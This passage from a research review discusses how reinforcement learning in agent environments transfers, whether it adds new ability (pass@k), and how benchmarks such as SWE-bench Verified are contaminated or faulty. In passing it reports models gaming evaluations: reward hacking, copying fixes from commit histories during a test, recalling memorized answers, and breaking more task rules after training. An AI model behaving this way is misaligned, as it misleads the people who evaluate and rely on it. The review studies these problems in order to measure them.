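The protection Liu and colleagues found from a warm start fits this pattern. Training in Sokoban cut the warm-started model's WebShop score from 38.3% to 34.0%. The version without a warm start, which had practised only briefly in WebShop, fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. The WebShop attempts in the warm start included failures, so exposure to WebShop may have been enough to help. But the warm start left out Sokoban, and training in WebShop cut the warm-started model's Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other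 version's stayed at about 12.5%. Losses may therefore be largest in environments that developers didn't include, which are also easy to overlook in testing.

Reinforcement learning should cause less forgetting than imitation because the model trains on its own attempts, which still reflect what it already does (*Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025). Forgetting can still occur when two environments reward conflicting behaviour on similar tasks, such as brief answers in one and detailed reasoning in the other. Training on its own attempts may also not be enough to protect a model. In experiments with robot-control models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that avoiding severe forgetting also depended on a large pretrained model and on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

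The alternative is to mix tasks from all the environments in one run. Xi and colleagues found that training in five environments in turn gave results close to those from a mixture, though the model forgot somewhat more in ALFWorld and SearchQA. They tried only a few of the possible orders. Both methods used all five environments, so the comparison can't show whether mixing improves transfer to an unfamiliar one.

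NVIDIA has tried both approaches with larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes training on all tasks at once as more stable and less prone to reward hacking than the company's earlier training in stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable gains from training in 21 environments together, but "severe regressions on other benchmarks" from training in a single environment. The Nemotron-Cascade models train in stages, from general skills to specialized ones. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a good order greatly reduces forgetting, but some abilities still drift as the number of environments grows. The developers therefore added a stage in which the model learns from whichever earlier version of itself was best at each kind of task.

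### Whether BabyAI's action list causes the damage

A model could fail in a new environment because the task or the interface is different. Xi and colleagues attribute the large drop in WebShop performance after training in BabyAI to BabyAI's list of valid actions. They think the model came to depend on the list, so it struggled to produce valid actions without one.

A student project tested this explanation with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The students trained one copy in BabyAI with the list and another with only general examples of valid actions. Both improved from 27% to 32%. Without the list, the copy trained with it still scored 27%, compared with 19% for the untrained model, so it had not become dependent on the list. In ALFWorld, both copies and the untrained model succeeded 1.3% of the time, and adding a list of actions there made no difference.

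The students conclude that BabyAI and ALFWorld require different strategies. In BabyAI, a model can usually go straight to an object it can see, but in ALFWorld it has to search several rooms and remember what it has done. In one ALFWorld attempt, the trained model had to heat an apple, found none in the fridge, and took a potato instead.

This weakens the explanation by Xi and colleagues but doesn't rule it out. In ALFWorld, 1.3% is one success in 80 games, so the test could not have detected a meaningful loss. The students also didn't test WebShop or the larger model, where the big drop occurred. But in the original study, BabyAI training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 even though that model had used the same list, which is another reason to doubt the explanation. Nobody has explained why the same training helped one size and harmed the other.

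### Training with varied harnesses

The harness is also part of the interface, and developers can change it without changing the task. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a coding model trained in a single harness can come to rely on how that harness arranges the history, or on its prompts telling the model to reflect or stop.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by varying five parts of the harness: the standing instructions, the tools, the format of the tools' output, the handling of history, and the workflow. They made three versions of each part, which combine into $3^5 = 243$ harnesses. One version of the tools replaces informative names with meaningless ones and adds decoy tools that do nothing. One version of the workflow makes the model plan and check its progress every three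 steps.

To keep training manageable, the researchers chose a balanced subset. Any two parts have $3 \times 3 = 9$ combinations of versions, and each combination had to appear equally often, say $\lambda$ times. The number of harnesses $N$ then has to satisfy

$$N = 9\lambda \quad \text{and} \quad N \geq 1 + 5(3-1) = 11,$$

where the second condition is a standard lower bound for designs of this kind. The smallest number that meets both conditions is 18, with each combination appearing twice.

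They trained two Qwen3 models on office-style tasks with files and tools. The larger one, with 30 billion parameters, had these scores on new tasks:

| Harness in the test | Before training | After training with one harness | After training with 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single training harness | – | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| 18 new combinations | 34.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Code | 37.6% | 46.0% | 49.6% |

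The model trained with one harness did 11.7 points worse on the same tasks when the harness changed. Varied training nearly removed this gap and barely lowered performance in the original harness. However, the 18 new combinations reuse parts that the varied training had included. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a stricter test because the researchers didn't build it, and varied training gave an advantage of only 3.6 points there.

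Some of that advantage may come from harder practice rather than variety. The single harness in the table was the plainest of the 243. Bai and colleagues also tried other single harnesses with the 4-billion-parameter model, including a more demanding one with renamed tools, decoys, shortened histories and compulsory progress checks. Averaged over three benchmarks in Claude Code, the plain harness gave 28.6%, the demanding one 36.1%, and the set of 18 37.2%. Variety made a clearer difference on the new combinations, where the set of 18 gave 40.9% and the demanding harness gave 35.8%.

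Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found hardly any benefit from training Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four coding harnesses. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 0.5 or 0.8 points in those harnesses, depending on how rewards were compared, and stayed about the same in an unfamiliar one. The choice of harness affected scores much more than the training did, with averages ranging from 2.1% in one harness to 9.3% in another.

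This doesn't contradict the result of Bai and colleagues, because the training produced almost no improvement, so there was little to transfer. It used only 183 tasks and mostly replayed old attempts instead of collecting new ones. But the study identifies a way varied training can go wrong. If every attempt at a task succeeds in one harness and fails in another, comparing all the attempts together makes GRPO strengthen whatever the model did in the easier harness, including habits that work only with that harness's tools.

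Developers have reasons to vary harnesses. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training with many small, purpose-built harnesses because commercial ones are hard to change one part at a time. In *Harness-S* (2026), the benefits of a related method carried over to Claude Code and another outside harness, though scores there remained lower than in the training harness.

Larger models' gains can also depend on the harness. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on real coding tasks in two harnesses. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 6.3 points in one of those harnesses but only 1.6 in Terminus 2, a gain that could be due to chance. They also trained the model to read charts using software that measures and enlarges them. Its score on a chart benchmark rose by 11.2 points with those tools and 0.2 without them,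 so it seems to have learned mainly how to use the tools.

### What small models and toy worlds can show

Experiments with small models and simple environments take little enough compute to run many times. Xi and colleagues could therefore train in each environment and test in all the others, and Liu and colleagues could change one feature of an environment and repeat each run three times. Their results show that a model can improve greatly in one environment without improving much in the others. They also suggest causes to test in larger models, such as how much a model has to read and whether it reasons before it acts.

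Some of a 41-point gain may come from learning basics, since small models often fail because they don't know which actions are valid or how to reply. Frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, have less of this to learn. Mehta and colleagues found different mistakes when they tested such models in Corecraft, their simulated computer parts shop. For example, when GPT-5.2 searched for all the orders of a product in November, it got ten results, the maximum the search could return, and treated the list as complete. Learning to notice a cut-off list could help in many other kinds of software, but a grid world offers little chance to practise it.

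In the few results from large models, a larger share of what the models learned carried over to other environments. The 357-billion-parameter model trained in Corecraft gained about 7 points on Toolathlon, compared with 11 on new Corecraft tasks. Mehta and Chen trained their model to answer questions about documents, which raised its score by 13.8 points on a document benchmark and by 8.0 on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks that require different tools. However, the share of AutomationBench tasks in which the model broke at least one rule also rose, from 35% to 40%. Training directly on tool use raised the AutomationBench score more, by 12.7 points, and led to fewer broken rules.

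These results don't show that size alone improves transfer. The large models were trained on more realistic work, and the outside tests resembled that training more than a shop environment resembles a grid world. Both studies come from Surge AI, which sells this kind of training material. The severe regressions in NVIDIA's single-environment training suggest that a large model can lose abilities too. To separate the effect of size from that of the environments, someone would have to train small and large models in the same realistic environments, one environment at a time, and test each model in all of them.

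## Whether training adds new ability or makes existing ability more reliable

A higher score after training can mean that the model now solves tasks it could not solve before, or that it more often finds solutions it used to find only occasionally. If reinforcement learning only improves reliability, the trained model is limited to tasks the original model could sometimes solve, and going beyond them requires better pretraining or imitating a stronger model.

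Researchers try to separate the two by letting a model attempt each task many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A task with a 5% pass rate has a pass@64 of 96%, while a task the model never solves has a pass@64 of zero. Testers don't know the true pass rate $p$, so they estimate pass@$k$ by making $n$ attempts and counting the $c$ successes. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain at least one success, $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

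Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and the model's pass rate is 30% on six of them and 5% on the other four. Training might have either of these results:

| | Six tasks | Other four tasks | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 20% | 98.5% |
| More reliable, same range | 90% | 5% | 56% | 98.5% |
| More reliable, narrower range | 90% | 5% on two, 0% on two | 55% | 79% |

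Either way, the model is far more useful to someone who runs it once, but it hasn't learned to solve a new task. In the narrower case, it no longer solves two tasks it used to solve about once in 20 attempts. New ability would show up as successes on tasks whose pass rate before training was zero or very close to it.

### The study that opened the dispute

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The starting models included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each model had $k$ attempts at each problem, with the largest $k$ usually between 128 and 1,024. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but on every mathematics benchmark the original models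 caught up when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

In a longer run with GRPO, the range of the 7-billion-parameter model kept shrinking while its pass@1 rose:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
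|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another version of this model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, before training and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the original 23.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach a correct numerical answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. The programming results showed the same pattern, and programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning selects from solutions the original model can already produce, whereas training a model to imitate a stronger one raised the share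 of problems it solved at every number of attempts. They suggested that reinforcement learning with many rounds of interaction with an environment might give a different result, but they did not test this.

### Why the range can shrink

Part of the decline comes from how training distributes its updates. A small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that increase, and this factor shrinks very quickly as $p$ grows. If the model solves a task once in eight attempts, the estimated $p$ is 1/8, and pass@256 is already within a trillionth of a percentage point of 100%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that further updates on such a task can't widen the model's range but still concentrate the model on the solutions it already favours.

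They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from those attempts because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves zero when every attempt gets the same reward. The researchers instead gave every failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, so the model became less likely to repeat those attempts.

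A drop in pass@256 is therefore a net change, and the model may still have solved some new problems. But a model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so some of the problems gained and lost may be due to chance.

### Longer training and tasks the model never solved

One reply to Yue and colleagues was that they had stopped training too early. ProRL (2025) trained for longer on more varied tasks. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL extended the range of puzzles the model could solve, among those the original model did badly on.

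Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a reason why length might matter. In their simplified model of GRPO, the expected change in the score that determines the probability $\pi(v)$ of a token $v$ is proportional to

$$\pi(v)\,\big(\hat{A}(v) - \bar{A}\big),$$

where $\hat{A}(v)$ is the token's advantage and $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The factor $\pi(v)$ keeps a rare token almost still at first, even if it leads to the best solution, while common successful tokens gain. Once a common token is close to certain, its own advantage dominates the average, so it gains little more, and a better but rarer one can begin to catch up. On this account, a model's range narrows first and can widen later.

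Other training runs show the opposite order. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that its range on two hard benchmarks was wider partway through training but narrower than the original model's by step 300. In the run by Chen and colleagues, new successes also peaked early while losses accumulated. Both runs may have ended before any later widening, but neither showed signs of it.

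Tasks that a model never solves before training provide a clearer test. Sun and colleagues used puzzles modelled on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming notation for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions written in it. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. Training with pass/fail rewards achieved nothing, as expected when every attempt gets the same score. With partial credit for each test case passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. After Sun and colleagues switched to pass/fail rewards, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its score rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

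This is strong evidence against an absolute ceiling, but the method didn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit. In another experiment, the model trained on writing simulations of bouncing balls with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving box. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two complications, up from nearly none, but still failed almost all problems that needed a different kind of solution.

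*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that reads images of mazes. The original model never solved mazes of five or more steps with at least two turns, even in 512 attempts. Training increased the length of the mazes it could solve from two steps to about six and raised its success rate on two-turn mazes to around 10%.

A small amount of imitation can also help a model learn to solve tasks on which all its attempts fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions to about 20 hard problems before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The models may have learned new methods from the worked solutions, so the result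 is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about imitation.

Training on varied environments may help preserve the range of problems a model can solve. Sancaktar and colleagues found that training on a mixture of four environments gave a slightly lower pass@1 on programming than training on their single environment, but a higher pass@10. Ten attempts are too few to find the limits of what a model can solve, and this comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that either could solve more than the original model.

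### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards are unrelated to whether their answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts the best-known case, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewards that tended to favour wrong answers sometimes helped too. A random reward doesn't indicate which answers are right, so the improvement must draw on something already in the model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the same training, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

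One explanation is GRPO's clipping, which limits the increase in an action's probability to a fixed fraction of its old value. A rare action can gain only a little before the update stops raising it, but an action at 90% can rise to 100%. Random updates might therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in computer code.

Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, became unstable with random ones, and collapsed when the rewards were reversed. *Exploration vs Exploitation*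 (2025) counters that its own training problems don't appear among the model's listed sources. The test problems could still be contaminated, however, and the paper notes that the model's developers acknowledged possible contamination involving the MATH dataset.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that neither explanation is complete. They compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, when its developers had begun training it on selected, higher-quality text. Both learned from the same recorded attempts at newly generated arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which version had made the attempts, and the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. Memorized answers can't account for all of these gains, because the problems were new.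 Since both versions learned from the same data, the gap between them points to a difference in the models themselves. Results varied widely between runs, and one run in the group that gained 4.5 points on average reached 80%.

The gain also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and their best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Training seems to have made the model use arithmetic skills it already had but rarely applied.

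These findings also complicate the pass@k dispute, because Chen and colleagues used the same Qwen model. If it had memorized some benchmark answers, they would appear in large samples before training and make reinforcement learning seem to add less than it does. Some of the rise in pass@1 also comes from how the model presents its answers. When the researchers accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response, the original model's scores rose on every benchmark.

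### Results from multi-step tool use

Most of this evidence comes from problems that a model answers in one reply. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a model that can search. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, once with GRPO and once by imitation. They then gave each version 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt. The hardest questions need two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model first has to find out who directed the film.

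| 100 questions of each kind | Solved by the original model | After imitation | After GRPO | Gained and lost with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without search (not in the training) | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 and 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 and 1 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 and 1 |

On the questions with sequential searches, GRPO lowered pass@1 slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%, and raised pass@64, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. The numbers are small. Gains and losses split 10 to 2 across the two kinds of search question, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Zhai and colleagues call this an expansion of ability, but their analysis suggests that training mainly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used.

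*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports tests on tasks that include a grid game and programming over several turns. Trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters kept outperforming the original models as both were given more attempts. This held for GRPO, PPO and a third algorithm that gives more detailed feedback on individual steps.

Some researchers remain sceptical that training adds new ability. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current methods mostly amplify lines of reasoning that become dominant very early in training. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the original model's limits as "largely unbreached". That is a fair description of pass/fail training on mathematics, but it is too strong as a general rule, because the Manufactoria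 and maze experiments produced success on tasks that the original models had failed in hundreds of attempts. It is less clear how often training on large, mixed collections of environments does the same, particularly for frontier models, which none of these experiments included.

### Reliability over many steps

Making a model more reliable is valuable even if the model can't solve any new problems. A high pass@64 is useful only if someone can recognize a successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. A programmer with good tests can generate 64 attempts and keep one that passes, but a shop handling a refund needs the first attempt to be right, because each attempt pays out money.

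Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If each of a task's $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $q$, and any mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability $q^n$. A model that is 99% reliable per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and raising its per-step reliability to 99.9% increases that to 90%.

Error recovery is valuable because real mistakes can often be fixed. If a model with a 1% error rate fixed half its errors, its success rate over 100 steps would rise from 37% to 61%. *OpenForgeRL* compared 100 attempts from before reinforcement learning with 100 from after it, and found that the trained model more often recovered from failed commands and reread its own changes to check them, although error recovery was still its weakest skill.

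Many failed attempts at long tasks also come close to success. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that, in 83 failed attempts at the programming benchmark DeepSWE by a model before RL training, the median attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. After training, the median number of steps per task fell from 150 to 98, which leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes.

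The more steps a task has, the harder it is to distinguish greater reliability from new ability. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail all 256 attempts in a pass@256 test and appear unable to do the task. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time, even though it could already do every step. Something similar may have happened in the mazes, where the original model could manage two steps and the trained model about six.

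## The argument that environments are built to fit benchmarks

Most of the gains described in earlier sections are on benchmarks. They are weaker evidence of general ability if developers choose their environments with those benchmarks in mind, as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks they do. In the November 2025 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, remarked that models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever found this confusing too, and gave the example of a model that does very well on hard tests but introduces a second bug when a programmer asks it to fix the first. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model apologizes and brings back the first one.

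Sutskever argues that developers don't have to think hard about what to include in pretraining, because they use nearly all the text they can get. Reinforcement learning forces them to choose, because someone has to build each environment and the possibilities are endless. In his account, developers want good benchmark results when they release a model, so they build environments that would help with those benchmarks. If models also generalize poorly, this training raises benchmark scores much more than it improves the models' other work.

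Sutskever compared models to two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve short algorithmic problems. One student practises for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorizing the techniques, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel guessed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then on generated variations.

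In Sutskever's analogy, a good result after 100 hours of practice is evidence of some underlying talent, which he could only call "it", whereas the same result after 10,000 hours may mostly reflect the practice. A benchmark score is likewise weaker evidence of general ability if the developer trained heavily for that kind of task, even if the training was useful.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

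Reinforcement learning by its nature requires a choice of tasks. Sutskever had only heard that companies have teams producing environments, but Barber and Denain's interviews and NVIDIA's published collection support the claim.

He said he thinks these teams take ideas from benchmarks, often inadvertently. Andrej Karpathy is more definite in a review of the year reproduced in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026). He points out that benchmarks are almost always environments with checkable results, so developers can train on something very similar. He considers it inevitable that laboratory teams build environments close to the benchmarks, and writes that "training on the test set is a new art form". This is an experienced observer's judgement, not a measurement. Public collections do show how easily environments can end up close to benchmarks. AgentScaler's generated databases closely matched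 τ-bench's official ones, and about three quarters of the environments in NVIDIA's main table also have a benchmark version.

Sutskever's firmest claim was that models generalize dramatically worse than people. The transfer experiments support part of this. Xi and colleagues' models gained far more in the environments where they had trained than in others. But in the few results from large models, a larger share of the gains carried over, and none of those studies compared models with people.

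The claim that all this explains the gap between scores and usefulness is conjecture. Sutskever said only that it "could explain" a lot. He also suggested, in what he called a more whimsical explanation, that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded. If so, a model might keep alternating between the same two bugs even if nobody had looked at a benchmark while building its environments.

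### Leaked answers, near-copies and familiar formats

The review *AI in 2025* describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture that includes real general improvement, hidden contamination and fitting to small sets of examples. These are hard to separate partly because people use "training on the test" to mean at least three different things, and developers need a different check for each.

In the plainest case, the model saw a benchmark's answers during training. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its tasks come from public repositories, which contain the fixes and which many developers use as training text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends protecting benchmark files with passwords and filtering training text for canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that a publisher puts in benchmark files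 so that developers can recognize copies and leave them out. Both measures protect only the benchmark's own files, so a model can still learn a fix from the original repository, its release notes, or a discussion on another site.

Developers can also test for leaks by questioning a finished model. OpenAI had GPT-5 try to extract the details of each task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 knew the task and its official fix, and had 15 turns to vary its approach. Another model judged how much each reply revealed, and a further check on the worst cases made sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could recall details of some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's identifier to reproduce details of the problem and its fix, and Claude quoted a comment from the affected code word for word. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models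 could recall. This kind of probe can prove a leak but can't rule one out, because a model may have learned from a fix it can't recite.

Near-copies are training tasks that differ from test tasks only in their wording, names or numbers. SWE-smith's method of undoing old pull requests could produce near-copies of SWE-bench tasks if applied to the same repositories, but Yang and colleagues excluded all 12 of SWE-bench's repositories. When developers can't exclude a source by name, they can search for shared word sequences, but this misses tasks that a language model has thoroughly reworded. Comparing meanings catches more, but someone has to decide how similar is too similar, and a strict limit also removes legitimate practice on the same subject. Overlap can remain uncertain even when the data are public. Wang and colleagues say only that the tasks Song and colleagues started from may overlap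 with τ²-bench.

The remaining case is a new task in a benchmark's format, such as a bug from a repository that SWE-bench never used, presented as a bug report with hidden tests. Contamination filters won't flag such a task, because it contains nothing from the test. Removing all such tasks would deprive the model of useful practice in repairing software. Yet familiarity with a format can inflate a score. Wang and colleagues' model improved greatly on a version of BFCL adapted to the tool interface it had trained with, but not when Dong and colleagues tested it on another version.

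Sutskever's argument is mainly about designing environments around benchmarks. Evidence of leaked answers shows that a benchmark is unreliable, but not that anyone designed environments around it.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

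The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one implementation. In a task from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not described in the report. A task from the mathematics library SymPy, for example, describes one of three problems that the original pull request fixed, but its tests cover all three.

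These percentages imply about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 tasks outside the audit have no faults. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. To score higher, a model would have to guess or remember the missing requirements.

Some models seem to have memorized fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. Faulty tests make leaks more damaging because they reject good solutions from a model that wasn't trained on the fix and accept a memorized copy of the fix.

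OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and draws on private as well as public repositories. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, warned against the switch, citing an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks that found many of the tests too lenient. One task asks for a way to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. In another task, the tests require a mistake that the programmers later corrected, so a correct solution fails.

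OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reached a similar conclusion. It reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the tasks broken, and software engineers found 249. The best model had passed about 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 had no serious fault, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the agents' 200 broken tasks had lenient tests. Even if the model passed all of these, it also satisfied strict, unstated or misleading requirements in at least 26 others, whether by chance, good judgement or memory.

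OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Those models had access to the answers during the test, so filtering the training text could not have prevented the copying.

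The case for leaks and faulty tests is strong, but these audits did not examine the laboratories' training environments. SWE-Bench Pro scores might have risen by 57 points in eight months because laboratories built environments to match the benchmark, but also because the models became much better at programming.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A benchmark with no leaks can still measure something narrower than the work it represents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a software project) from three projects to review 296 code changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, wrote the code, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

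The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR removed stray debugging files and asked the maintainers not to object to a lack of new tests, both of which favoured the models. Because such judgements vary, METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had once accepted, and they accepted 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

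On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the tasks. The maintainers accepted the models' changes on about 21%, or roughly 31% after the adjustment. METR puts the adjusted gap at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 reviews, but raising or lowering the 68% by its own standard error would move the gap by about three points.

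Some rejected changes merely had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or failed to solve the problem. The share of acceptable changes hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. More of Opus 4's changes passed the tests, but the maintainers then rejected them for their quality.

METR's study gives good evidence of a gap between the test score and the acceptance rate, but little evidence that the gap was growing, as it should if developers were fitting their models ever more closely to the benchmark. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

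It also doesn't show where the gap came from. Unit tests don't detect poor style, whether or not a model has trained on them. But when such tests are the only grader, training doesn't reward improvement in anything they leave out, so it could preserve an existing gap.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which a human programmer would normally have, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may differ for current ones. METR connects the result with its earlier finding that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI in early 2025. At that time, leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

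### When environments and benchmarks copy the same work

An environment may resemble a benchmark because both copy the same job. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, describes suppliers dividing the economy into sectors and then into specific jobs, such as financing the purchase of a company in another country. They hire an expert in that job to design the documents, spreadsheets and success criteria. Experts also write the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, and trained reviewers grade the results. A model that practises in such an environment could do better on a benchmark like this because it has learned something about the job.

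One way to tell whether training taught the job or only the benchmark's peculiarities is to have people who do the job judge the results without using the benchmark's grader. If it taught only the peculiarities, most of the gain should disappear. In METR's study, a rough test of this kind, the later models also did better by the maintainers' standard, though from a lower level, so the rising scores can't have come entirely from fitting to the tests.

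### Greenblatt's case for broad ability

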